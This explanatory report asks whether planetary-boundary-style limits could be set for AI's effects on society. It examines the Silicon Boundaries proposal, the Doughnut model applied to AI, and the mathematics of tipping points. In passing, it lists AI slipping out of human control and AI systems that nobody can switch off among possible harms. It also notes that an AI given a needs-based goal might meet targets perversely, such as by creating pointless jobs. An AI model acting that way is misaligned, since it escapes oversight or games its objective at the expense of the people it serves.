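# Could a safe operating space be defined for AI in society?

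## What is a safe operating space?

"Safe operating space" is a term from Earth-system science, which studies the planet's air, water, ice, land and living things as one connected system. It means the range of conditions in which human pressure on the planet stays within all nine proposed limits. Each limit applies to a process that keeps the Earth system stable, such as the climate or the flow of fresh water, and scientists call the scheme the planetary boundaries framework. Its best-known limit is 350 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Several countries, cities and companies have used the framework to judge their own effect on the environment. In 2026 researchers at Oxford and elsewhere began to ask whether similar limits would make sense for artificial intelligence. The answer depends largely on how scientists arrived at the original numbers, and on how much of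 each number is measurement and how much is choice.

### Origin and revisions

Johan Rockström, the founder of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, led the group of 28 scientists who proposed the framework, according to the Centre's *Planetary Boundaries*. Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009) made the full argument in a paper also titled *Planetary Boundaries*, and the same group's *A Safe Operating Space for Humanity* (2009) summarized it in the journal Nature. The group drew on the limits-to-growth studies of the 1970s and on the precautionary principle, the rule that one should not wait for proof before guarding against a grave harm. It added a focus on the processes by which the planet regulates itself. It set numerical limits for seven of the nine processes and concluded that humanity had already crossed three of them, for climate change, biodiversity loss and the nitrogen cycle. It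 called these numbers "rough, first estimates only".

Two large revisions followed. *Planetary boundaries* (Steffen, Richardson and colleagues, 2015) reported that four boundaries had been crossed. It added regional limits for several processes, because a global total can hide severe damage in one river basin or farming region. It also named climate change and the state of the biosphere as "core" boundaries, because crossing either one could by itself push the planet into a new state. *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson, Steffen and colleagues, 2023) was the first version to assess all nine boundaries, and it found that six had been crossed.

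Since 2024 the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany has published a yearly update. Ocean acidification became the seventh crossed boundary in 2025, and the newest edition, *Planetary Health Check* (2026), still lists seven of the nine boundaries as crossed. Thompson (2026) reports in *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them* that all seven are at their worst values since 2009.

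The rise from three crossed boundaries to seven reflects both real deterioration and better measurement. Chemical pollution, for instance, had no quantified boundary in 2009, so nobody could have counted it as crossed.

### The method in order

Defining a safe operating space starts with choosing a process. Rockström's group looked for processes whose disruption could push the planet out of its present state, so even this first step required a judgment about which changes would be unacceptable. The group also set an "ethical time horizon", short enough for today's decisions to affect the harm and long enough to protect many generations.

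The control variable is the measured quantity on which the limit is set, and the response variable is the condition that people want to protect. For climate, the concentration of carbon dioxide is a control variable and a stable climate is the response. The group wanted control variables that applied everywhere, tracked the process reliably and had good data behind them, but in practice it used what was available. The phosphorus that reaches the ocean is a measure of human pressure, while the extinction rate is a measure of the damage itself. The difference matters for policy because a government can restrict fertiliser fairly directly but can lower an extinction rate only by working on its many causes.

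A limit also needs a baseline, a state that counts as normal. The framework uses the Holocene, the relatively stable period of about 11,700 years in which people developed farming and built cities. According to Steffen and colleagues, this is because the Holocene is the only state of the planet that we know for certain can support societies like today's.

Once scientists have a baseline, they estimate how far the control variable can move before the system changes character. A threshold is the point at which a system's response changes sharply. For example, fertiliser can wash into a clear lake for years with little visible effect before the water quickly turns murky. A tipping point is a threshold past which the change feeds itself and is hard to reverse. When ice melts, it exposes a darker surface that reflects less sunlight and absorbs more heat, which melts more ice. PIK's *Planetary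 Health Check 2025* (2025) lists the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, major ocean currents and the Amazon rainforest among the parts of the Earth system that can tip.

Scientists don't know exactly where most of these thresholds lie and can usually give only a range of values for the control variable, called the zone of uncertainty. The last step is to set the boundary at the cautious end of this zone, where the evidence suggests that the chance of crossing a threshold is still very low. Steffen and colleagues also keep the boundary short of the threshold because a society needs time to notice that it is in trouble and change course, and because the climate keeps responding long after emissions fall.

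Rockström and colleagues set each boundary on the assumption that humanity stays within all the others, because damage to one process can bring the danger point of another closer. Seven boundaries have been crossed, so that assumption no longer holds, and some of the boundaries may allow too much damage.

### Carbon dioxide as a worked example

For climate change, the 2009 group chose two control variables, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and radiative forcing. Radiative forcing is the change since pre-industrial times in the balance between the energy that reaches the Earth and the energy that leaves it. The group proposed boundaries of 350 ppm for carbon dioxide and +1 watt per square metre for radiative forcing.

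The figure of 350 ppm is based largely on the history of ice. Evidence from the past 65 million years suggested that the planet was mostly free of ice until carbon dioxide fell to about 450 ppm, give or take 100. This implies that the large polar ice sheets could begin to disappear if carbon dioxide rises to somewhere between 350 and 550 ppm. That range became the zone of uncertainty, with its lower end as the boundary.

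There were two more reasons for the cautious choice. The climate models of the time predicted about 3°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, but they included only fast effects, such as changes in water vapour and sea ice. Including slow effects, such as shrinking ice sheets and shifting vegetation, raised the estimate to about 6°C. And in 2009, with the concentration already at about 387 ppm, Arctic summer sea ice was retreating and the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets were losing mass.

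In 2015, Steffen and colleagues lowered the upper end of the zone based on the evidence, narrowing it to 350–450 ppm, and left the boundary unchanged. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold* reported that the upper end was still 450 ppm in the 2025 assessment.

The air held about 280 ppm of carbon dioxide before the industrial revolution and passed the boundary of 350 ppm in 1987. The global average for 2025 was 426.8 ppm, according to the World Meteorological Organization's release *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026). That is about 77 ppm past the boundary and roughly three quarters of the way through the zone. The same concentration would be less than two fifths of the way through the wider zone of 2009.

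Two reasonable measures of the same process can put it in different zones, and the second control variable gives a worse result for climate change. Its zone runs only from +1.0 to +1.5 watts, and the measured value had reached +2.3 by 2011. This would explain why *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) lists climate change among four boundaries in the high-risk zone, even though carbon dioxide has not reached 450 ppm.

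### Why a boundary is not a threshold

A threshold is a property of the system. It exists whether or not anyone knows about it, and no vote or treaty can move it. A boundary is a limit that people choose, usually short of a suspected threshold. Rockström and colleagues acknowledge that the safe distance depends on "normative judgments of how societies choose to deal with risk and uncertainty". A boundary can move because new evidence changes the estimate of a threshold, or because people become more or less willing to take a risk.

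Ocean acidification shows how far a boundary can be from a threshold. Corals and many shellfish build their skeletons and shells from a mineral called aragonite, which dissolves if unprotected when seawater's aragonite saturation falls below 1. That threshold is precise and well understood. Surface water averaged 3.44 before industrialisation, and the 2009 group set the boundary at 80% of that, or about 2.75. The group chose this value, which it called "subjective", to keep polar waters from becoming corrosive and to leave most corals in adequate conditions. Better chemistry would not have settled where to put the boundary, because the choice depended on how much damage to marine life to accept before the threshold was reached.

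Everyday usage blurs the distinction between a boundary and a threshold. The oceans had crossed a boundary, but the Down To Earth headline described them as crossing a "dangerous threshold" in 2025. Average surface water was far from a saturation of 1.

Crossing a boundary therefore does not necessarily produce a visible event. Katherine Richardson, the Earth-system scientist who led the 2023 revision, compares it to high blood pressure, which raises the risk of a heart attack without guaranteeing one. Atmospheric carbon dioxide has been above the 350 ppm boundary for almost forty years, and the large ice sheets are still there. Their survival does not refute the boundary, because it describes a rising risk, but this also makes a boundary hard to disprove by waiting to see what happens.

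### Boundaries with no known global threshold

In the simplest case, a boundary is set well before a dangerous threshold. For several of the nine boundaries, including land use, scientists know of no planet-wide threshold. Clearing forest for crops can ruin a region, but the 2009 group thought a single global threshold unlikely.

It set boundaries for such processes anyway, for two reasons. Local collapses can add up to a global problem if they happen in enough places. A slow loss of forests or soils also weakens the planet's ability to absorb shocks, which brings other processes closer to their thresholds. When forests store less carbon, for example, more of it stays in the air. But there is less to base such a boundary on than there is for carbon dioxide, and Steffen and colleagues concede that it is harder to place. Some scientists doubt that it should count as a boundary.

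The ozone hole over Antarctica was a clear example of a threshold, and atmospheric scientists did not foresee it. But the ozone boundary covers the layer outside the polar regions because thinning there would harm far more people, even though that part of the layer has no clear threshold. Ozone is also the framework's main success. Countries agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), an interactive companion to the PIK report, credits that agreement with the layer's recovery, though Sangomla notes that the recovery has slowed.

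The table lists the limits that Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009, what they knew about a global threshold behind each, and the status Sangomla reports for 2026. Later revisions changed several control variables and numbers, so the 2026 status does not always refer to the limit shown.

| Process | Limit proposed in 2009 | Global threshold, as understood in 2009 | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
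| Climate change | 350 ppm of carbon dioxide; +1 watt per square metre | Several, in parts of the system such as ice sheets | Crossed, high risk |
| Ocean acidification | At least 80% of pre-industrial aragonite saturation | Likely | Crossed, increasing risk |
| Ozone depletion | Less than 5% loss | Clear over Antarctica, not elsewhere | Within the boundary |
| Nitrogen and phosphorus | 35 million tonnes of nitrogen a year from the air; phosphorus flow to the ocean under 10 times the natural rate | Unknown for nitrogen, probable for phosphorus | Crossed, high risk |
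| Freshwater use | 4,000 cubic kilometres a year | Regional only | Crossed, increasing risk |
| Land use | 15% of ice-free land under crops | Unlikely; regional ones likely | Crossed, increasing risk |
| Biodiversity loss | 10 extinctions per million species a year | Local and regional ones likely | Crossed, high risk |
| Aerosols (airborne particles) | None | Unknown | Within the boundary |
| Chemical pollution | None | Largely unknown | Crossed, high risk |

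### The Doughnut

All nine boundaries are maximums, so a world could stay within all of them while most of its people went hungry and still count as safe under the framework. Steffen and colleagues accept that the framework leaves out equity and say that how societies develop within the limits is a political decision.

Kate Raworth, an economist at Oxford, tried to fill this gap in a 2012 paper for the charity Oxfam. Raworth drew the planetary boundaries as the outer edge of a ring and added an inner edge, a social minimum that covers food, health, education, income, political voice and other essentials. Raworth called the area between the two edges a safe and just space, and the model became known as the Doughnut because of its shape. Many countries both fall short of the inner edge and overshoot the outer one. Researchers applied the model to about 150 countries in 2018 and found none that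 met its citizens' basic needs while using resources at a level the planet could sustain.

The two edges have different origins. Raworth based the inner edge, the social minimum, on the aims behind the United Nations' development goals, which are commitments that governments have made to one another. This edge is a standard of decency, so it does not need to mark a threshold at which society tips into another state. Nobody claims, for example, that this happens when school attendance drops below a certain figure.

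### From the planet to AI

The natural candidate for what to measure in applying the method to AI is deployment, meaning the amount, kind and speed of AI use in a society, as distinct from what a model can do. For example, a model's ability to write a passable legal complaint affects a court only when people use it, so the relevant measures are how many people file such complaints each month and how quickly that number is growing. A measure of deployment would be the control variable, and the response variable would be a condition worth protecting, such as public trust or a court's ability to decide cases on time. The Doughnut adds a complication, since a society might also lose something by using too little AI.

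The existing boundaries for climate change and freshwater already cover the electricity and water that AI consumes. The remaining question is whether anyone could set limits of this kind for AI's effects on how people inform themselves, earn a living and govern themselves. Societies have no agreed baseline like the Holocene, and people, unlike ice sheets, react to forecasts about themselves.

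## Who has proposed one for AI, and what have they set out?

The most detailed proposal is Silicon Boundaries, a set of limits on what AI and related technologies do to society. It comes from Jakob Thomä, a co-founder of the research organisation Theia Finance Labs in Berlin, and Ben Caldecott, the director of the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group at the University of Oxford. It is the closest of the proposals to the planetary boundaries framework, but by early December 2026 it still had no numerical limits. A group of economists around Daniel O'Neill at the University of Barcelona applied the Doughnut to AI instead. Narrower ideas include the Human Utility Factor, which concerns work, and the Earth alignment principle, which mainly concerns the planet.

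### From the carbon bubble to the Silicon Bubble

Thomä and Caldecott developed the concept in September 2025 and published a first report on it in March 2026, after six months of workshops, interviews and reading. "Silicon" stands for computer chips. Besides AI, the concept covers social media, screen use, robots and quantum computers, because all of these run on computing power, or "compute". But much of the research they cite on loneliness and screen time is about phones and social media, so a limit based on it could be a poor guide to AI in a law firm or a bank.

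Both authors come from sustainable finance, which studies what environmental limits mean for investors. They borrowed from an older argument about fossil fuels. If the world can burn only so much carbon before it warms by 2°C, and energy companies own more than that, some of their reserves will have to stay in the ground. Investors who price the companies as if they will sell all their reserves are paying too much. This overpricing is called the carbon bubble.

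Thomä and Caldecott think something similar could happen to AI. If technology companies build more computing capacity than society will tolerate, some of it will stand idle and its owners will lose money. They call this risk the Silicon Bubble. They cite a Morgan Stanley estimate that spending on data centres will total $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028.

The carbon argument works because climate scientists can estimate how much carbon is left to burn. A chart in the March report gives the remaining budget as 565 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2011–2050. Nobody has a comparable figure for compute. Another diagram in the report compares carbon with silicon, and shows a limit of 1.5°C for carbon but only question marks for silicon. It lists screen time, the spread of digital services and computing power beside the question marks as candidate control variables.

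### What the framework covers

Thomä and Caldecott sort the possible harms into nine categories. The table shows how many entries each category has, with some examples.

| Category | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Information integrity and shared reality | 6 | Disinformation; AI agents that pose as people |
| Social cohesion and connectedness | 5 | Loneliness; screens in place of meeting in person |
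| Political stability | 4 | Automated propaganda; AI that slips out of human control |
| Economic participation and distributional stability | 5 | Lost jobs; wages set by algorithm |
| Physical and mental health | 5 | Addictive design; medical errors by AI |
| Safety, security and the state's monopoly on violence | 6 | Autonomous weapons; cyber-attacks |
| Financial stability and capital misallocation | 3 | Overinvestment in compute; trading algorithms that all act alike |
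| Rights, consent and human dignity | 6 | Mass surveillance; AI systems that nobody can switch off |
| Environmental sustainability | 5 | Data centres' use of energy and water; electronic waste |

The March report describes "over thirty individual boundaries", and the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries* page now gives the number as 45. The newer figure is probably an exact count of the same list, because the entries in the March report already add up to 45 and the authors still call the framework version 0.1.

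Most of the entries name harms but do not yet set boundaries in the planetary sense, which are values on a scale, such as 350 ppm of carbon dioxide. Someone could set a limit on electronic waste in tonnes, but it is much less clear what to measure for the "erosion of epistemic commons", or damage to a society's shared knowledge. Some entries are causes, such as addictive design, and others are results, such as loneliness, so a single chain of events could count as several crossed boundaries. Thomä and Caldecott have therefore largely completed the first step of the planetary method, choosing what to worry about.

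They also expect the boundaries to affect one another. Thomä compares this to biodiversity loss, which makes the planet more likely to cross other boundaries. For example, if many people lose their jobs, a society may become easier to stir up with propaganda. But such effects are hard to study because the list's 45 entries form 990 pairs, compared with 36 for the nine planetary boundaries.

### Still no thresholds

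The March report deferred definitions and thresholds to version 1 of the framework. In May 2026 the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group still described the nine categories on its *Silicon Boundaries* page as an "initial draft" and promised workable thresholds once the boundaries were in place. The current page, from early December, says that work on the thresholds is under way, but no numbers have appeared.

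The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's launch press release, *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), gives some idea of where the boundaries might come from. It announces a three-year research programme with six strands, one of which combines "boundary indicators and expert scoring". The other five cover causes and the size of the risks, scenarios, the labour market, tools for investors, and public policy. The release gives no details of who the experts would be or what they would score.

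Earth-system scientists also relied on expert judgement, so using it is not a weakness in itself. But they could check their judgement against 65 million years of evidence about ice. Experts scoring social cohesion would have much less evidence to check against, and their scores might mainly reflect how worried they were.

For now, Thomä and Caldecott use the framework without numbers. In November 2026 they published their first assessment of a company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and was about to list on the stock market. Caldecott (2026), in *What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?*, reports that the company's business directly touches 20 of the 45 boundaries. Its record may ease the pressure on four of them and add to it on eight, and is mixed on the other eight. Thomä and Caldecott credit Anthropic, for instance, with refusing to let its models run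 fully autonomous weapons, but note that it has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing capacity ahead of revenue, which gives it a reason to fill that capacity.

An assessment like this shows whether a company adds or relieves pressure, but not how close society is to a limit. A company that adds a little pressure close to a limit could do more damage than one that adds a lot far away from it, and the assessment doesn't distinguish between these cases. The charts of how Anthropic might move the safe operating space are labelled "Illustrative schematic only, not estimates". Data are missing even where measurement should be easy. The assessment found no figure for energy use, emissions or water use in the company's publications or stock-market filing.

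### Four scenarios for investors

The March report is written for people who decide where money goes, and its scenarios reflect this. Thomä and Caldecott adapted them from climate scenarios published by the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors. The adapted scenarios vary societal risk, which is the chance that AI pushes society past its limits, and transition risk, which is the chance that investments in AI lose their value.

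In the Goldilocks scenario, both risks stay low because the technology's benefits outweigh its harm. In the Luddite scenario, regulation, a consumer backlash and poor economics hold AI back, which spares society but hurts the technology sector. In Gilded Cage, AI spreads without constraint and does serious harm, but technology also contains the political and economic fallout, leaving an economy of winners and losers. In Icarus, AI spreads just as freely, social systems break down, and the investments fail because the expected benefits never arrive. The authors don't give probabilities, but they say Goldilocks is unlikely without a joint effort by governments, companies and the public.

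In the report's pessimistic case, AI could raise unemployment rates by 5–10%, and political instability could reduce global growth by 10%. The report also puts the current cost of mental ill health at about 2% of the US economy, but that figure covers mental illness in general, most of which has nothing to do with AI. These estimates suggest how bad the damage might be beyond a limit, but even if they were exact, they would not show where the limit is or whether society is close to it.

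The investor's viewpoint also affects what counts as safe. The current page includes a lower limit, which the May version did not have, as well as an upper one. In *What do investors believe about AI?*, Caldecott (2026) explains that below the safe operating space, society misses out on benefits and capital built for greater use is stranded. It is odd to treat stranded capital as a sign that society has left its safe operating space. The loss from a half-empty data centre falls mainly on its owners, whereas patients suffer when a hospital goes without a good diagnostic tool.

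Caldecott also presents fifteen questions on which "reasonable investors might disagree", such as whether to slow the progress of the most capable models. Each question has two answers, which allows for 32,768 sets of beliefs, and the programme groups the common ones into seven types, from "Safety first" to "Growth first". Investors of different types would presumably set many of the limits differently.

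### Differences the authors concede

Thomä and Caldecott write that the science on compute and its effects "is not settled", and they acknowledge where the comparison with the planet fails.

They emphasise most that their limits can move. A society can push them outwards with stronger regulation, better digital skills, sound institutions and more offline activities, or bring them closer by neglecting these things. For example, a country that teaches people to recognise faked videos can probably cope with more of them. The limits therefore differ between societies, and a single global figure like 350 ppm would make little sense for most of the 45 entries.

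Thomä contrasts this with the climate, where "the physics does not negotiate", and gives 1.5 and 2 degrees of warming as examples of clear physical thresholds. This overstates the contrast, because governments chose those two figures as targets in the Paris Agreement of 2015. They are boundaries, and the thresholds behind them are uncertain. But Thomä's main point is still right, because the temperature at which an ice sheet becomes unstable does not depend on how well a country runs its schools.

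The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group (2026) argues in the brochure for its June summit that what people do with AI matters as much as how much of it they use. The same chips can be used to read medical scans or run thousands of fake social media accounts, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whether it comes from a hospital or a casino. Compute alone would therefore be a poor control variable. Thomä and Caldecott accept that a society might sensibly limit compute for personal consumption while expanding it for healthcare. At the summit, the Oxford group also asked investors which limits mattered most and how to measure them.

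The authors also concede that AI has large benefits and that nobody knows at what level its total harms would exceed them. AI may also shift its own limits by strengthening or weakening the institutions that keep it in check, which the authors list among their open questions. The programme's page illustrates the possibilities with four charts that show the same rise in AI use. In one, the safe operating space expands as use rises, and society stays within it.

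A limit that moves lets governments strengthen society instead of restricting AI, or do some of both. But it also makes the idea harder to test. If AI use doubled and society held together, the limit might have been higher than people thought, or it might have moved in the meantime. Nobody could tell which without a way to measure the limit separately.

### Three points in one definition

At the launch, Caldecott defined a Silicon Boundary as the point at which AI "begins to erode" one of the conditions a society needs to function, such as trust between people, and then described the same point as the threshold where the costs start to outweigh the benefits. The programme's pages add that crossing it can, in some cases, lead to irreversible tipping points. A copy of the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries* page on the website of Oxford's Smith School of Enterprise and the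 Environment still has this wording, a few lines above a newer definition that starts by comparing benefits with instability. Both versions treat the start of erosion, the point where costs outweigh benefits, and the risk of irreversible change as if they belonged to one limit.

They can be far apart, as an invented example shows. Let *x* be the level of AI deployment in a society. Suppose the total benefit is 8*x*, so each extra unit of deployment adds the same benefit, and the total harm is 0.1*x*², so each extra unit adds more harm than the one before.

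| Deployment (*x*) | Benefit (8*x*) | Cost (0.1*x*²) | Benefit minus cost | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.1 | 7.9 | Erosion has already begun |
| 40 | 320 | 160 | 160 | An extra unit stops paying |
| 60 | 480 | 360 | 120 | Tipping point, by assumption |
| 80 | 640 | 640 | 0 | Total cost catches up with total benefit |

Erosion begins as soon as *x* rises above zero, because the cost does too. A limit there would rule out almost all AI, including uses that do far more good than harm. For example, at a deployment level of 10, the benefit is 80 and the cost is 10.

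"Costs outweigh benefits" can refer to the next unit of deployment or to the totals. The next unit adds 8 to the benefit and about 0.2*x* to the cost. These are equal when *x* is 40, and beyond that point further deployment does more harm than good. The total cost exceeds the total benefit only when *x* is above 80. At 80, a society is no better off than it would be with no AI, and it has given up the net gain of 160 it would have had by stopping at 40.

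Neither formula includes a tipping point. Where change becomes irreversible depends on how the society works, for example on how far distrust can spread before it becomes self-reinforcing, and the tipping point could be anywhere on the scale. If it is at 60, the society crosses it while AI still has a net benefit of 120, and anyone who watches only the totals will see no reason to stop. Past that point, the cost formula no longer applies, and cutting deployment back to 50 would not undo the damage. If the tipping point is at 30, even the cautious limit of 40 is too high.

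Each kind of limit also requires different evidence. To find 40 or 80, researchers would have to weigh benefits and harms on one scale and decide, say, how many early cancer diagnoses make up for a given loss of trust, and whose trust counts. To find 60, they would have to understand how societies break down, but would not have to consider the benefits. The planetary boundaries are of this last type, and the scientists who set the carbon dioxide limit did not factor in the benefits of burning coal.

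The planetary method would also leave a margin. If the best evidence placed the tipping point between 50 and 70, the method would set the boundary at 50. Thomä and Caldecott instead define a Silicon Boundary as the threshold itself, so a society could respect the boundary and still reach the threshold.

### The Doughnut applied to AI

AI researchers use "alignment problem" for the difficulty of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that it is also an economic problem. In their view, companies that compete for profit in an economy that aims at endless growth are likely to build AI that serves growth, even where this harms people or the planet. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should stop treating a larger economy as a goal.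 Many economists reject that view, but one can use the Doughnut to measure what AI does without sharing it.

The paper's main alternative to growth is "satisficing", which means meeting several needs well enough instead of maximizing one quantity. The Doughnut suits this well because it has a separate minimum for each need. In the paper, the needs are non-substitutable, so better healthcare does not make up for lost jobs.

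To show how this might work for AI, they compare the state of the world in 2022 with a scenario of AI development. In the scenario, AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity, but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion. It also eases the pressure on the planet from land conversion and nutrient pollution, but adds to climate change and water use.

The scenario's 2022 figures are real data, but the changes from them are hypothetical. These changes illustrate what could happen and are not measurements or forecasts, though they broadly match existing research. O'Neill and colleagues cite a systematic review of studies on AI and human wellbeing, in which about half the studies took a positive view and half a negative one. The studies were most positive about income, cognitive capabilities and health, and most negative about inequality, social relationships and employment.

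The same review found that over 80% of studies on AI and the environment were positive. O'Neill and colleagues are not much reassured, because most of those studies treated AI as a tool for a specific environmental problem and left out its effects on the wider economy. When a factory becomes more efficient, its owners often use the savings to produce more, and total resource use can go up. This rebound effect, as economists call it, is the main reason O'Neill and colleagues want fixed caps on resources, possibly including compute.

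They also suggest using the Doughnut as a goal for AI systems. They argue that an AI tasked with giving everyone enough within the planet's limits would be less likely to end in disaster than one tasked with maximising economic output. This is a reasonable argument against single-minded goals, but the paper doesn't test it experimentally. A system could also meet minimum standards in ways nobody wanted, for example by creating pointless jobs to raise employment.

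The Doughnut could also supply indicators for the Earth alignment principle, which Gaffney and colleagues proposed in *Nature Sustainability* in 2025. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability* lists the principle's three criteria. AI should speed up the shift to sustainable production and consumption, or at least not obstruct it. People everywhere should have fair access to AI tools for sustainability, without power concentrating in a few hands. AI should also support social cohesion, trust and reliable information. The principle includes the social criteria largely because people need trust and good information to look after the planet. It sets no limit on how much AI a society can absorb.

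### Stability or needs

Silicon Boundaries is about when AI destabilises a society, while the Doughnut, as O'Neill and colleagues use it, is about whether AI helps to meet people's needs within the planet's limits. People using the two can reach different conclusions from the same facts.

In the hypothetical scenario, four social conditions improve and three get worse. Under the definition in Silicon Boundaries, the society could still be inside its safe operating space, because the gains could outweigh the losses. Under the Doughnut, the three shortfalls remain, however large the gains elsewhere. Gilded Cage, which Thomä and Caldecott count as a scenario of high societal risk, is also a hard case. Their definition depends on instability, but a deeply unequal country that uses technology to keep unrest down might be stable for decades. Under the Doughnut, its inequality would count from the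 start.

The Doughnut is less suited to sudden breakdowns. Its social indicators measure how many people fall short in a given year, so a government could use them to detect a collapse after it happened, but not to judge how close one was. They also don't identify causes. If employment falls, the indicator doesn't show whether AI or a recession was responsible. Silicon Boundaries aims to fill both gaps by linking the use of AI to a breakdown and giving warning before it happens.

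The Doughnut has the practical advantages that its data already exist and that its social minimum does not depend on any breaking point. Thomä and Caldecott's limits can work as a warning only if social systems have breaking points and researchers can find them before a society reaches them.

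## Do social systems have thresholds that can be found in advance?

Some social systems clearly have thresholds. A bank can survive months of lost deposits, but once enough customers believe it will run out of cash, the rest rush to withdraw their money and it does run out. It is much harder to find such a point before a society reaches it. Ecologists can experiment on fenced plots of land, yet they still disagree about how common thresholds are. In economics, a well-known threshold for government debt largely disappeared when other economists checked the calculation. For AI, a limit that compares the speed of change with society's ability to keep up may be easier to defend than one that requires knowing where a tipping point is.

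### How gradual pressure produces a collapse

The standard example of a tipping point is an overgrazed pasture. Ecologists first described this kind of collapse in work by Noy-Meir in 1975, according to *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025). A simple version of the model has one equation:

dV/dt = V(1 − V/10) − cV²/(V² + 1)

*V* is the amount of vegetation, and dV/dt is the rate at which it changes. The first term is growth, which stops when the vegetation reaches 10, the most the land can carry. The second term is how much the animals eat, which is little when vegetation is sparse and close to *c* when vegetation is plentiful. The grazing pressure *c* is the control variable, and it rises when a farmer adds animals.

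The vegetation stays constant when growth equals grazing. If *c* is 2, this happens at three levels above zero: 0.68, 2 and 7.32. At a level of 2, growth and grazing are both 1.6, but this balance is unstable. With slightly more vegetation, growth exceeds grazing and the vegetation increases to 7.32, and with slightly less it declines to 0.68. The same herd on the same land can therefore have a lush pasture or an overgrazed one, depending on what happened earlier.

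The table gives these levels for different grazing pressures. The last column shows how long a lush pasture takes to recover half of what it loses in a small shock, such as a dry month. One unit of time is roughly how long sparse, ungrazed vegetation takes to grow to 2.7 times its size.

| Grazing pressure (*c*) | Lush state | Dividing line | Overgrazed state | Half-recovery time of the lush state |
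|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.89 | None | None | 0.9 |
| 2.0 | 7.32 | 2.00 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 5.84 | 3.69 | 0.46 | 3.6 |
| 2.6 | 5.00 | 4.56 | 0.44 | 18 |
| 3.0 | None | None | 0.36 | None |

A farmer who slowly raises the grazing pressure from 1 to 2.6 loses a bit less than half of the vegetation. Just above 2.60, the lush state and the dividing line meet and vanish, and the vegetation falls from 4.78 to 0.44. The pasture recovers only when the pressure drops below about 1.79, which means removing almost a third of the herd, not just the last few animals added.

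Whether a tipping point exists depends on the details. *Catastrophic Phase Transitions and Early Warnings in a Spatial Ecological Model* (Fernández and Fort, 2009) shows that this model has two stable states only if the land can carry more than about 5.2 units of vegetation. On land that can carry only 5, the same increase in grazing produces a smooth decline. The tipping point also disappears if the animals' consumption follows a different curve, for example if it rises in proportion to the vegetation.

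To predict the collapse, then, the farmer would need the right equation with the right constants. Nobody has an equation this good for public trust or for how a court works, although researchers have built simple models of how AI could cause a society's knowledge to collapse.

### When the speed of change does the damage

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways a system can tip. Pressure can pass a critical level, as in the pasture. A random shock can push the system over the dividing line. At a grazing pressure of 2.6, the lush state is only 0.44 above that line, so one bad season could be enough. In the third, rate-induced tipping, conditions change faster than the system can follow, although it could have coped with each of them if they had arrived slowly.

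In the simplest model, a system is always catching up with a moving target, and it tips if it falls too far behind. The gap settles at the target's speed divided by the rate at which the system catches up.

Suppose a country's institutions close the gap between themselves and current technology at a rate of 25% a year, and can tolerate a gap of up to 8 units. If the technology advances by 1 unit a year, the gap never exceeds 4, because 1 divided by 0.25 is 4. If it advances by 3 units a year, the gap grows towards 12 and passes 8 after about four and a half years, when the technology has advanced by about 13 units. At the slower speed, the technology would reach the same point after 13 years, and the gap would still be below 4. The threshold in this example is a speed of 2 units a year, not a level of technology.

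Real systems may fail at slower rates of change than this model predicts. Ashwin and colleagues also analyse the equation dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, where λ is an outside condition that rises at a steady speed *r*, and μ is a positive constant. If *y* stands for x + λ, then dy/dt = y² − μ + r. The system can keep up only if *y* can stay constant, which requires y² = μ − r. That is impossible when *r* is greater than μ, because a square cannot be negative, so the critical speed is μ. An estimate based on how the system recovers from small disturbances would be 4μ, which is too high because the pull back towards equilibrium weakens as the system falls behind.

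A limit on how much a technology is used could therefore miss the danger of it spreading too fast. A school system might adapt to every pupil having an AI tutor if the change took twenty years, but fail if it took two. The mathematics shows only that such a failure is possible. Ashwin and colleagues apply it to a simple climate model, and no one has yet shown that a society has tipped in this way.

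### Why ecologists disagree about thresholds

In 2020 a group of ecologists tested whether thresholds show up in field data. They pooled 36 meta-analyses, each of which combines the results of many earlier studies. These covered 4,601 measured effects of pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing, mostly from field experiments. If thresholds were common, the effects should fall into separate clusters, with small effects below the threshold and large ones above it. The results should also become more scattered as the pressure crosses the threshold.

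None of the 36 datasets had separate clusters, and only three had a change in scatter consistent with a threshold. Effects often grew with pressure, but gradually and with a lot of variation.

The group then ran the same tests on simulated data with thresholds built in. The tests found the thresholds in clean data but usually missed them once the group added moderate noise. So the study doesn't show that thresholds are rare. Critics pointed out that if every lake has its own threshold, pooling many lakes will blur them into a smooth curve. Many individual studies report thresholds, and *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* attributes the contradiction partly to differences in scale and method.

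The critics also argued that a threshold can be useful even if nobody knows exactly where it is. In some experiments, people who shared a resource avoided overusing it once they knew that a threshold existed. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't help a government choose a number. One attempt at a biodiversity limit put the threshold somewhere between 30% and 90% of the original number of plants and animals, a range that *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations* describes as too wide to be of much use for policy.

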